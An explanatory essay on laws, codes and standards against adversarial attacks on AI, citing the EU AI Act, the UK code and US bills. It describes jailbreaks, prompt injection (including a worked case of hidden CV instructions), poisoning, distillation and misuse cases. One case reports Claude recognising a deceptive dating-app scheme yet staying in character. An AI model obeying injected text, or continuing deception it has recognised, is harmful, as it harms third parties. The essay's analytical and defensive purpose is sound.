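# Codes of conduct and regulation against adversarial exploitation of AI: what they can and cannot achieve

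## Attacks on AI systems and the kinds of rule that address them

Adversarial exploitation of artificial intelligence means deliberately making an AI system do what its developer, operator or user did not intend, for harmful ends. A person may talk a chatbot into giving help that its developer trained it to refuse, or hide instructions in a web page that an AI assistant will later read. In 2013, researchers described one weakness of this kind in programs that classify images. Governments became concerned about such attacks around ten years later, when companies began selling large language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it) to the public and then connected them to email, files and payment systems.

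Governments and companies have responded to attacks on AI systems with laws, technical standards and voluntary codes. Many of these call for resistance to attack, which no known defence fully provides. People who accept this still disagree about what to do. Some want binding law because they think companies will otherwise spend too little on defence. Others prefer voluntary codes and standards, which are quicker to revise than statutes. Some critics think such rules call for more than engineers can deliver, and others would rather the law target misusers and harmful uses than weaknesses in the technology.

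### A model and the system around it

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training produces and a computer uses to turn an input into an output. A system is what people use. It contains a model, the company's standing instructions to the model, filters that check inputs and outputs, user accounts, and any tools it can operate, such as a browser or a mailbox. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that contains a GPT model.

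Safeguards, or measures intended to stop misuse, can be part of the model or the system around it. Refusal training changes the model's parameters so that it turns down harmful requests. Filters, account monitoring and access limits are part of the system. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model, but the download doesn't include the developer's system.

A fraud case shows that harm can depend on the system around a model as well as on the model itself. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on abuse of the company's Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a China-based studio that ran more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, investigators found more than 4,700 Claude-powered personas talking with at least 25,000 people, whom the studio had told that everyone on the apps was human. Each conversation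 on its own read like ordinary companion role-play, and the model could not see the advertising and payment scheme that made it deceptive. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, however, Claude's reasoning identified the harm and its replies still stayed in character, so part of the failure was in the model.

The distinction between models and systems causes problems in law. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, point out that the Act's duties on high-risk systems (those in strictly regulated uses such as recruitment, credit or medical devices) apply to whole systems, while most research on defences studies models alone. They also find no clear legal line between the two. A regulator assessing a hospital product therefore needs more than laboratory results about the model it is built on. The UK government's *Code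 of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) addresses the problem by defining roles instead. "Developers" create or adapt a model or system, and "System Operators" deploy it in their own infrastructure. One firm can be both.

### Users who misuse a model

In misuse, the attacker is the user, who wants help that the developer meant to withhold. The people harmed are mostly third parties, such as the targets of a fraud or a break-in.

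The best-known method is the jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to refuse. Any customer has enough access to use one. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests, so an attacker doesn't need a new method for each one. Jailbreaks now affect what models do as well as what they write. *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a finding by the security firm Malbear Labs that a jailbroken agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) from the Chinese company DeepSeek had spent two weeks attacking a European telecoms company.

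A user can also remove a model's safeguards by training it further, which requires either the weights or a developer's service for customising models. Someone who has the weights can do this on a private machine, where no filter or account monitor is running, and the developer cannot recall the altered copy.

Much misuse involves neither technique. Anthropic reports that people who built an AI platform used in virus research had it send other, more permissive models the prompts that Claude would refuse. Claude wrote much of the code for this, which they described as a remedy for excessive refusals. Other misusers hide who they are. One French-speaking activist ran a month of intrusions against European political parties, media and think tanks entirely on stolen API keys, the secret strings that let a customer's software use a model and identify the customer to bill. Anyone monitoring the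 accounts would have seen the activist's traffic mixed with that of the keys' rightful owners.

### Third parties who attack a system that others rely on

Here the attacker is an outsider, and the user or the company running the system is usually among the victims.

In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page or email, and the system follows them. The attacker does not need an account on the system, only a way to get it to read the text. The damage depends on what the system is allowed to do. Anthropic traced one case to a Russian-speaking criminal who had earlier broken into hotel-booking platforms. This person planted instructions in the automated test environment of a company that sells AI services, which exposed the credentials stored there, including working keys for several AI providers. A follow-on campaign using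 similar techniques hit roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. Its stated goal was to gain access to an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt to do so failed.

Data poisoning means corrupting training data so that the trained model misbehaves. An attacker must get material into the data, which may only require publishing a web page if developers collect text from the open web. Everyone who later uses the model is exposed. The UK government warns that developers are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. It asks them to record where and when they obtained their training data so that they can at least trace a reported attack.

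An adversarial example is an input altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model makes a mistake. Changing a few pixels can make an image classifier give the wrong label, which harms whoever relies on it. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) explain in their survey of the field, *Never compromise with vulnerabilities*, that what an attacker can do depends on access. In a "white-box" attack, the attacker knows the model's design and parameters and can calculate which small change to the input will move the output most. In a "black-box" attack, the attacker can only send queries and study the answers, or build the attack on a different model and hope it also works on the target. White-box attacks are stronger but less realistic against a deployed commercial product, although anyone can mount one against an open-weight model.

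Models also err on altered inputs when nobody is attacking them. Nolte and colleagues give the example of a hospital that buys a new X-ray machine, whose images differ slightly from those in the training data. EU lawmakers put accidents of this sort under "robustness" and deliberate attacks under "cybersecurity". Engineers use "adversarial robustness" for how well a system keeps behaving as intended when someone is trying to make it fail, so "robustness" can mean different things in statutes and technical papers.

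Attackers can steal data or the model itself. They can query a model to find out whether a particular person's record was in its training set ("membership inference") or to reconstruct parts of that set ("model inversion"), both of which harm the people the data describe. To get the model, they can steal the file of weights in a conventional break-in or copy the model's abilities by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Distillation is a standard and legitimate technique, as US security agencies acknowledged in an advisory of 8 September 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The agencies objected to covert extraction through misused accounts and intermediaries that disguise the customer. They named six Chinese companies and called the practice the "critical core" of those companies'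 model development, as quoted in SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The largest campaign that Anthropic has measured, which it attributes to Alibaba, involved over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026.

Distillation is hard to classify as either misuse or attack. The distiller is a kind of user, but the developer bears the direct loss. Distillation also poses an indirect risk to everyone else, because the copied model does not inherit the original's safeguards.

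In most other cases jailbreaks and prompt injections are easy to tell apart, but rules that simply demand resistance to manipulation don't distinguish between them. A developer facing a jailbreak can check the user's identity, limit the account or close it. After a prompt injection, closing the account would punish the victim. It is more useful to limit what the assistant may do in response to an email, or to ask the user to confirm a payment. A rule's wording can also fit one kind of attack better than the other. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to withstand "unauthorised third parties", a phrase that describes the sender of an email containing malicious instructions better than it describes a paying customer.

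### Why a patch does not close them

An ordinary software flaw is a place where the code does something its programmer did not intend. Once an engineer corrects it and sends out an update, the same attack fails on every updated copy.

A developer trains a model by adjusting billions of parameters until its outputs on a great many examples look right. The same process determines how the model responds to inputs nobody tried, including jailbreaks, which it handles exactly as it handles any other text. The developer therefore has no single place in the model to correct. More training can stop a known jailbreak and its close variants from working, but it leaves an unknown number of others.

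OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an attack of this type. The operators wanted the model's protected reasoning, the internal record of how it works through a task. They obtained it by manipulating their interactions with the model, without breaking any encryption or getting into a database.

Attackers can succeed by trying many techniques. Anthropic reports that one AI laboratory tested over twelve thousand requests on Claude, each using a different technique to draw out its reasoning. The great majority failed, but the laboratory then used the few that had worked in a much larger campaign. Jiang and colleagues conclude from their survey that defences tuned to a fixed set of attacks often do badly against adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defence and revised until they work. The UK government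 acknowledges in its own code that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems whatever controls organisations apply.

Many problems around AI are conventional, such as keys left in public code, and conventional fixes work on them. Anthropic responded to one method of extracting reasoning by changing its interface so that new accounts can no longer edit the text that precedes the reasoning. This ordinary patch was possible because the weakness lay in the system.

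### A misuse campaign in the Central African Republic

Developers regularly publish accounts of the misuse they catch, but few of these accounts include what the model refused and what the user did next. Anthropic included both in its account of an influence operation in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic.

A Russian-speaking user there produced daily content for a local station, Radio Lengo Songo. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, created and funded the station in 2017, according to the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner. The user supplied topics and talking points, and Claude turned them into scripts, posts and briefings that favoured Russia and the country's government and attacked France and the opposition. The user also had Claude avoid formatting typical of machine-written text so that the output would pass for a local journalist's work.

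Claude also drafted employment contracts that required loyalty to the president and to Russia, and a scheme for scoring the staff's articles. The user then asked it which employees to keep and which to fire. The user also kept data on opposition politicians up to date and forged gendarmerie and defence ministry documents.

Refusal training worked at one point, when Claude refused to name real people as militants. The user wanted them named so that the security forces would target them, and switched to claims from anonymous sources after the refusal. When Claude flagged the political weighting in the staff scores, the user kept the weighting under a neutral label. None of this took much technical skill. Most of the planning seems to have happened offline, and the model received a series of editorial and office tasks, few of which were alarming on their own.

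Anthropic first identified the network after a tip from INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner, not through account monitoring. The two groups' reporting also confirmed who was involved. Anthropic removed the account and built automated detection from the patterns it had found. By then, FM radio had been broadcasting the material daily, and local news outlets had carried it. Anthropic placed the operation in the fourth of six categories on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far such content spreads. It linked the user to a Wagner influence branch that it believes Russian foreign intelligence now controls. Outsiders have to rely on the company's report of the refusals because it holds the conversations.

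Later cases look similar. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes one Russian and one Iranian campaign. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the Russian operatives set up a fake research centre and recruited people in Latin America who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Much of what the centre published was these employees' own research, which a filter for machine-made propaganda would not have caught.

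### The instruments, from hardest to softest

Account removal, the measure that ended the Bangui operation on Claude, rests on a company's own rules. Several harder instruments stand above those.

A statute is a law that a legislature passes and authorities and courts can enforce with penalties. The main example here is the EU AI Act of 2024, which applies directly in every member state and sets duties according to risk. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, with extra duties for the most capable, known in the Act as models with systemic risk. Statutes can also bind attackers, as laws against fraud and computer intrusion already do.

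Statutes of this type state aims and leave the detail to others. In the EU, much of the detail comes from harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that the European standards bodies write with industry at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission accepts a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. Following the standard is voluntary, but Nolte and colleagues note that the presumption is a strong incentive, because a company that doesn't follow the standard must show by other means that it meets a loosely worded duty.

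A code tied to a statute serves a similar purpose with less legal force. Signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (GPAI Code) of July 2025 is voluntary. Signing and following it is a recognised way to show compliance with the AI Act, but a company that declines must still meet the Act's duties.

A government-written voluntary code has no such statute behind it. It is a published set of practices that organisations may follow or decline without legal penalty. In the British code of January 2025, the word "shall" marks something the code requires, but a firm that ignores such a requirement breaks no law by doing so. These codes can become more binding over time. The UK government wrote this one partly as a basis for an international standard, and buyers or insurers can write a standard into their contracts.

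In a joint pledge, companies publicly make the same promises, often at a government's invitation. Seven American companies made one at the White House in July 2023, and sixteen from several countries made another around the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. The main pressure on signatories to keep a pledge is the risk to their reputations.

A company's own policy is the softest of these rules for the company itself, which writes it and can rewrite it when it likes. But the policy can bind users quite firmly, because the company can cut off their access. Anthropic bars use of Claude from certain countries, and in May 2026 it used that policy to close the accounts of researchers working on toxins, without having to prove harmful intent.

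The first rules aimed at these attacks came about a decade after the research that described adversarial examples in neural networks, and most of them appeared within about three years of each other.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Christian Szegedy and colleagues describe adversarial examples in image classifiers |
| September 2022 | The programmer Simon Willison gives prompt injection its name |
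| July 2023 | Seven US companies make voluntary commitments at the White House, including security testing before release |
| November 2023 | The UK's National Cyber Security Centre publishes guidelines for secure AI development |
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul |
| August 2024 | The EU AI Act enters into force |
| January 2025 | The UK government publishes its voluntary code on the cyber security of AI |
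| July 2025 | The European Commission publishes the GPAI Code |
| August 2025 | The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply |
| August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties begin |

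## The case for binding law

Supporters of binding law start from the fact that misuse of AI can harm people who have no contract with the developer. The Central Africans who heard the Bangui scripts on the radio had none with Anthropic, and the target of a romance fraud has none with the company whose model wrote the messages. A developer and its customers can agree on any level of security that suits them both, without having to consider the harm an attack does to others. Economists call such harm an externality, and governments regulate pollution because it also harms people outside the transaction.

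Safeguards also cost money. Suppose a better filter would cost a developer €10 million a year in computing and in lost business from honest customers it wrongly turns away. It would save the developer €4 million in abuse and bad publicity, and outsiders €30 million in fraud losses. (These figures are invented.) The filter would produce a net gain of €24 million overall, but the developer would be €6 million worse off, and a rival without the filter could charge less. A law requiring every developer to use the filter would remove the rival's advantage.

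People who misuse AI can also switch to the supplier with the weakest safeguards. The virus-research platform described earlier sent the prompts that Claude would refuse to more permissive models, so Anthropic's restraint did little to protect others in that case. The European Commission reasoned similarly when it proposed the AI Act. In its impact assessment, which Nolte and colleagues quote, it argued for putting the requirements into law so that "substandard operators" would have to improve their procedures.

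Finally, only the law can oblige a company to admit inspectors, hand over its test results or take a product off the market. Britain has no such law, so its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, depends on the companies' cooperation. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of MPs, found that this cooperation does not guarantee that companies will give access to models before release, disclose incidents, or act when the government judges a model less safe than they do. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, said "we cannot allow AI companies freedom to unleash dangers they cannot control" in the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

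These arguments explain why developers might protect other people too little, but not what level of protection a legislator should demand. The EU AI Act shows how hard that level is to specify.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout their lifecycle. The duty falls on the provider, the Act's term for the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name.

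Paragraph 5 deals with deliberate attacks. Its first sentence requires high-risk systems to be resilient when unauthorised third parties try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. That sentence contains no exceptions. The second says that technical solutions must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", which the law firm Lewis Silkin reads as an element of proportionality. The third names the attacks that the solutions must address "where appropriate":

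- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which means tampering with ready-made components that a developer trains further
- adversarial examples, also called model evasion
- confidentiality attacks, such as working out whose records were in the training data
- model flaws, which the paragraph does not define

The provider's measures have to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" these attacks. Because prevention is only one of these five duties, a provider that can't stop every attack can argue that it complies if it notices attacks quickly and limits the damage. The article doesn't name jailbreaks or prompt injections, and it has several ambiguities. One is that "unauthorised third parties" poorly describes a paying customer who uses a jailbreak.

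Article 55 imposes four duties on providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing"; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents without undue delay; and give the model and its physical infrastructure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection".

Recital 114 of the EU AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the law, says that providers should evaluate a model, particularly before first putting it on the market. It adds that either the provider's own staff or independent outsiders may do the adversarial testing.

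Recital 115 extends the cybersecurity duty beyond preventing theft of the model's weights. It lists "circumvention of safety measures" among the things that protection against malicious use or attack should consider, alongside leaks, unauthorised releases and theft of the model. A jailbreak circumvents safety measures, and this phrase is the closest these provisions come to mentioning jailbreaks. The duty to resist them therefore rests on a phrase in a recital. Recitals are not strictly binding, although Nolte and colleagues note that the EU's Court of Justice has treated them as highly authoritative.

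Neither article sets a limit on how often attacks may succeed. A developer could red-team its model thoroughly, record that the testers broke its safeguards, reduce the resulting risk by checking who its customers are, and still reasonably argue that it had met Article 55.

The penalties are large. Under Chapter XII of the Act, a provider that breaches its duties on high-risk systems faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. The higher tier of €35 million or 7% is for practices that the Act bans, so it doesn't apply to weak security. Giving the authorities incorrect or misleading information can bring a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1%.

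Article 101 sets the same ceiling of 3% or €15 million for providers of general-purpose models. The Commission can fine a provider for an intentional or negligent breach, for refusing to supply documents or access to the model, or for ignoring a measure the Commission has requested. Under Article 93, that measure may be withdrawing the model from the market. Supporters of binding law say no voluntary arrangement can supply these powers over access, evidence and withdrawal.

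### State of the art and acceptable risk

Two earlier articles moderate the requirement in the first sentence of Article 15(5), which, read alone, seems to call for something no engineer can deliver.

Under Article 8, high-risk systems must meet the requirements "taking into account" their intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art", meaning the best practice generally recognised at the time. A provider does not have to use a defence that a single laboratory described last month. The standard also rises without new legislation, because if most competent providers adopt a filter, a provider that leaves it out will find the omission harder to justify.

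Article 9 requires a risk management system that runs for as long as the product does. The provider has to:

1. identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when customers use the system as intended;
2. estimate the risks from intended use and from reasonably foreseeable misuse;
3. evaluate further risks that come to light in data collected after the system goes on sale;
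4. adopt measures against the risks.

The article then limits these duties to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The provider must eliminate or reduce these risks "in as far as technically feasible", and adopt mitigation and control measures where elimination is impossible. The residual risk must be such that it "is judged to be acceptable", but the article does not specify who makes that judgment. The provider will usually decide first, and an authority may disagree later.

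The Act requires testing before the system goes on the market, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". For example, the metric could be the attack success rate, with a limit of 1% as the threshold. A probabilistic threshold allows for the fact that a system may fail some of the time. The Act doesn't set the number, requiring only that it suit the system's intended purpose.

Safety law has dealt with similarly uncertain risks before. British law requires employers to reduce many workplace risks as far as is reasonably practicable, and courts and inspectors decide what that means for a particular machine. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* takes a comparable approach to the AI Act and uses cases such as critical infrastructure to show how more severe risks trigger stricter controls. A standard of this kind makes a duty of resilience workable, but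 a provider may not learn whether it did enough until an authority examines the system.

### Hidden text in a job application

These articles would apply, for example, to a system that ranks CVs for employers. Recruitment is a high-risk use, for which Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* gives a compliance date of 2 December 2027. An applicant can hide an instruction to rate them highly in their CV, for instance in white text on a white page. If the system follows the instruction, the employer gets a worse shortlist and a better-qualified person may lose an interview.

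The provider would first have to decide whether the attack falls under Article 15(5). The applicant is entitled to send a CV but not to change how the system scores it, so "unauthorised third party" reasonably describes the applicant. The risk is well known and arises while the employer is using the system as intended, so a provider could hardly leave it out of the risk analysis that Article 9 requires.

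To reduce the risk, the provider could convert each CV into an image and read the text from that, which would remove most of what a human can't see. It could flag any file whose stored text differs from its visible text. It could also restrict the model to filling in a fixed form about qualifications and calculate the score with ordinary software. Applicants could still put instructions in visible text, or write persuasive sentences that raise the score without giving any instruction. The provider would have to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

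The explanation must include test results. Suppose the provider sets a 1% limit on the attack success rate in advance. Its testers add hidden text to 1,000 old applications that the system had rejected, and 4 now reach the shortlist, so the system passes with a rate of 0.4%. The testers then study the filter and revise their text, and 60 applications get through, or 6%. An employer that receives 200 doctored applications a year could expect about one wrongly shortlisted candidate at the first rate and twelve at the second. Article 9 requires a threshold but does not say whether testers must adapt their attack to the defence, and in this invented case the system fails only if they do.

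Under Article 13, the provider must also tell employers in the instructions for use what level of cybersecurity it tested for and what could lower it. It must keep monitoring the system after the sale, since applicants share tricks. For most recruitment systems, the provider itself carries out the conformity assessment (the formal check before sale), so an authority may see the evidence only if it asks or after something has gone wrong.

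Many makers of CV tools build them on another company's general-purpose model. According to Paul Weiss, under the Commission's draft guidance, suppliers of multi-purpose systems that want to avoid the stricter duties should consistently exclude high-risk uses in their documentation, marketing and contracts. A supplier that does so leaves the toolmaker responsible for resisting hidden text, even though the weakness is in a model that the toolmaker did not train and may be unable to change.

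### American laws and bills

The two main American state laws require much less than Article 15. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and how they protect unreleased weights from theft. They must also publish a report when they release a new model and notify the state of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

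SB 53 goes a little further than disclosure, though it does not set a level of robustness. A company has to follow the framework it publishes, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But the framework is the company's own policy, so it may promise little, and the company may change it if it publishes the new version with its reasons. The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage in a single incident, which is far more harm than a jailbreak used for ordinary fraud would cause.

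New York's RAISE Act follows a similar design. The governor signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers broadly the same companies, gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required a degree of actual safety, because it barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That clause was dropped in negotiations with the governor.

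Congress had several proposals but had not passed a comparable law by the autumn of 2026. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind and freeze state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group also thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The freeze would presumably reach SB 53 and the RAISE Act, since both regulate developers.

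An audit is stronger than disclosure because an outsider checks the company's account, but it amounts to a robustness requirement only if the auditor has a set level of robustness to check against. The same goes for the audits in a House bill that would also require transparency and incident reporting from developers of advanced AI, described in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). None of the eleven bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. The debate also includes the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) presented in July as potentially the first comprehensive federal framework for overseeing the most advanced AI.

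A Senate draft goes furthest towards requiring safety. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that negotiators want to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. According to the article, the draft would also override state AI laws. A duty of care obliges a company to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. Unlike SB 53, it would let a court decide whether a developer's safeguards were good enough, but normally only after someone had been hurt. The government could block a model earlier if it has a test for deciding which models are unsafe.

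The draft's prospects looked poor when it appeared. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in mid-September and reported that President Trump remained opposed to regulation. Existing American law mainly requires disclosure, and only from the largest developers.

### Ten gaps in British law

Britain has promised binding rules for longer than most countries but has not yet passed them. In *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs, Rough (2026) recounts that the Labour Party's 2024 manifesto proposed binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Labour won the election, but by October 2026 the government had not introduced a bill to do this. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave ministers a power to make regulations on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used it.

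Two parliamentary committees pressed for more that autumn. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). Its 20 recommendations would require due diligence from both developers and the organisations that use their systems, according to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026). On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in the country's framework. It was writing about AI safety in general, but each gap is relevant to attacks.

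| Gap identified by the committee | Bearing on adversarial exploitation |
|---|---|
| 1. No definitions of acceptable harm or risk thresholds | No authority has said how often an attack may succeed |
| 2. No statutory power to gain access to models | Government testers can attack only the models that companies offer them |
| 3. No independent verification of safety claims | A company can say its safeguards held without letting anyone check |
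| 4. Weak controls on training, containment and use inside companies | Thieves or insiders can reach a model before its release |
| 5. No requirement for safety evidence before release | A developer may sell a model first and find a universal jailbreak later |
| 6. No mandatory incident reporting | Other developers may never hear of an attack that worked |
| 7. No power to restrict or halt deployment | Ministers cannot order a badly protected model off the market |
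| 8. Weak safeguards for irreversible release | Nobody can recall open weights after users have stripped their protections |
| 9. Inadequate liability and redress | Victims outside the contract may have nobody to claim from |
| 10. Weak protection for whistleblowers | Staff who know of a weakness risk their jobs by reporting it |

The EU AI Act fills several of these gaps for the most capable models. It gives the Commission access to models, requires reports of serious incidents and allows the Commission to restrict a model's sale. The EU is not much better off than Britain on the first gap, because Article 9 requires risk to be acceptable but leaves the threshold to be settled case by case. Several of the other powers depend on that threshold. An inspector with access to a model can measure how often attacks succeed but has no agreed figure to compare the result with.

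The committee called for five approaches together, rather than a single law: targeted regulation of known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. It acknowledged that most leading models come from companies in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law. A British statute could set conditions for selling a model in Britain, but it would have little effect on a Chinese open-weight model that a fraudster had already downloaded.

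Byrne put his concerns to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, at a hearing on 30 November. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham called the day "the start of a new conversation about AI" and read out a letter in which the AI Security Institute warned that companies were now using AI to build their next models. Byrne wrote that his committee's report already contained many of the principles Burnham set out.

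### Microsoft's call for compulsory testing

Some companies that binding law would regulate also support it. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Microsoft describes AI development as a race that companies and countries are running without rules.

Under the proposal, companies would test their own models rigorously, qualified third parties would assess them independently, and governments would test for the most consequential risks. Outside scrutiny would increase with the risk. Microsoft would reserve compulsory government testing for models that advance the frontier, because their capabilities may be new and their risks less well understood. It adds that governments' expertise and sensitive data matter most for these tests. A government testing whether a model can help build a weapon, for example,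 may know things about weapons that it can't share with a company.

Testing alone does not make a model harder to attack, so under Microsoft's plan the results would inform decisions about which models may proceed and with what safeguards. Governments would set "safety and robustness standards", and legislation would establish in advance the measures an authority could apply, starting with demands for more information, testing or monitoring and going as far as limits on access to computing power. This scheme is more demanding than SB 53, though it does not specify what a robustness standard would contain.

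Microsoft also wants suppliers to check their customers, as banks do. Suppliers would identify who is obtaining large amounts of computing power or access to high-risk capabilities, and watch for signs that someone has taken over an account. An identity check alone would not have caught the French-speaking activist who used stolen API keys, because the keys' owners would have passed it.

Microsoft has a commercial interest in compulsory testing. It sells AI models and the computing power that other developers rent, and it can afford a testing process that a new competitor might not be able to. It also wants governments to build on practices that industry has already developed, which would favour the companies that developed them. But it asks for the tests to apply to frontier models whoever makes them, and it says that governments should keep authority over the requirements and the final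 decisions. A large developer's acceptance of compulsory testing weakens the claim that such a rule would be unworkable, although it is not evidence that the tests would find the attacks that matter.

### Speed and small firms

Critics of binding law object that legislatures are too slow for this field, and the AI Act's history supports their objection. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed and before prompt injection had a name. The attacks listed in Article 15(5) are largely those researchers had studied in image classifiers and similar programs. The high-risk duties will start to apply in December 2027, more than six years after the proposal, because the European Parliament (2026) and the member states postponed them to allow time to develop the necessary standards.

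Supporters reply that a statute can set the aim and leave the methods to documents that are easier to revise. The duty in Article 15(5) covers attempts to alter a system's outputs in general, so it can apply to prompt injection even though the article's list of attacks does not mention it. The state-of-the-art test in Article 8 becomes stricter as defences improve. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee accepted part of the objection and said that regulation would have to become more flexible to keep pace. This approach works only if the supporting documents are ready on time, and the postponement shows that in Europe they were not.

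The other common objection is that compliance is harder for small firms. A company with ten employees has to read the same legal text as one with ten thousand, and it may have nobody who knows how to run an adaptive attack. Lawmakers have partly addressed this by exempting small firms from the heaviest duties. Article 55 applies only to the most capable models, which few small companies can afford to train, and SB 53 applies its main duties only to companies with revenue above $500 million.

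The AI Act is also more lenient with small providers of high-risk systems. Their maximum fine is the lower of the two ceilings instead of the higher, so a firm with a turnover of €20 million can be fined at most €600,000 for weak security, rather than €15 million. In 2026 the EU extended this treatment to small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger firms. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists further relief, including simpler technical documentation and proportionate quality management.

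That relief changes the paperwork and the penalties more than the duties. White & Case notes that smaller firms must still meet many of the same substantive requirements, so a start-up that sells CV screening will have to deal with hidden text as a large competitor does. Supporters of binding law defend this because an applicant who loses an interview to someone with a doctored CV is harmed just as much when the screening system comes from a small company.

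## The case for voluntary codes and standards

The delay to the AI Act's high-risk rules gives supporters of voluntary codes an argument. The EU passed the law first and then had to wait for the technical standards that explain how to follow it. Supporters of codes would reverse the order. Engineers would work out a practice and see which parts hold up against attackers, and lawmakers would make those parts compulsory later if necessary.

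Codes are quick to write. The British government opened a consultation on AI security in May 2024 and published its finished code at the end of January 2025. Independent experts drafted the safety and security chapter of the GPAI Code in nine months. Mistakes also do less harm in a code. A company that finds a provision useless can drop it and explain why, whereas a bad clause in a statute binds everyone until a legislature finds time to amend it.

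Those drafting a code can also draw on people who know the attacks. The UK government's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) records 123 responses to its consultation. Of the individuals who replied, 44% worked in cyber security or IT and 20% were academics. Some respondents sent examples of attacks on particular AI systems, and officials used these examples when they revised the text.

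Finally, a technical document can cross borders more easily than a statute. Britain took its code to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), which has over 900 member organisations from more than 60 countries. An American developer that sells in Britain, Germany and Japan can follow one ETSI standard in all three, even where their laws differ.

### The British code

The Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI has 13 principles covering an AI system's life cycle from design to disposal. For each phase, the table gives one requirement that relates to attacks.

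| Phase | Principles | Example of a requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of threats<br>2. Design for security as well as performance<br>3. Evaluate threats and manage risks<br>4. Enable human responsibility | Give the system only the permissions it needs on other systems |
| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets<br>6. Secure infrastructure<br>7. Secure the supply chain<br>8. Document data, models and prompts<br>9. Test and evaluate | Publish a policy for receiving reports of vulnerabilities |
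| Deployment | 10. Communicate with users and others affected | Tell users about the system's limitations and likely failures |
| Maintenance | 11. Provide updates, patches and mitigations<br>12. Monitor the system's behaviour | Keep logs of what the system and its users do |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly | Securely delete data when retiring a system |

The code places most of its duties on developers and system operators, and some on "data custodians", who control permissions for a system's data and look after the data's integrity. It also covers end-users, meaning employees and consumers who use AI, but mainly as people the others must inform and protect. It leaves out academics who build systems purely for research, and warns that some of the developers' duties fit open-source models less well.

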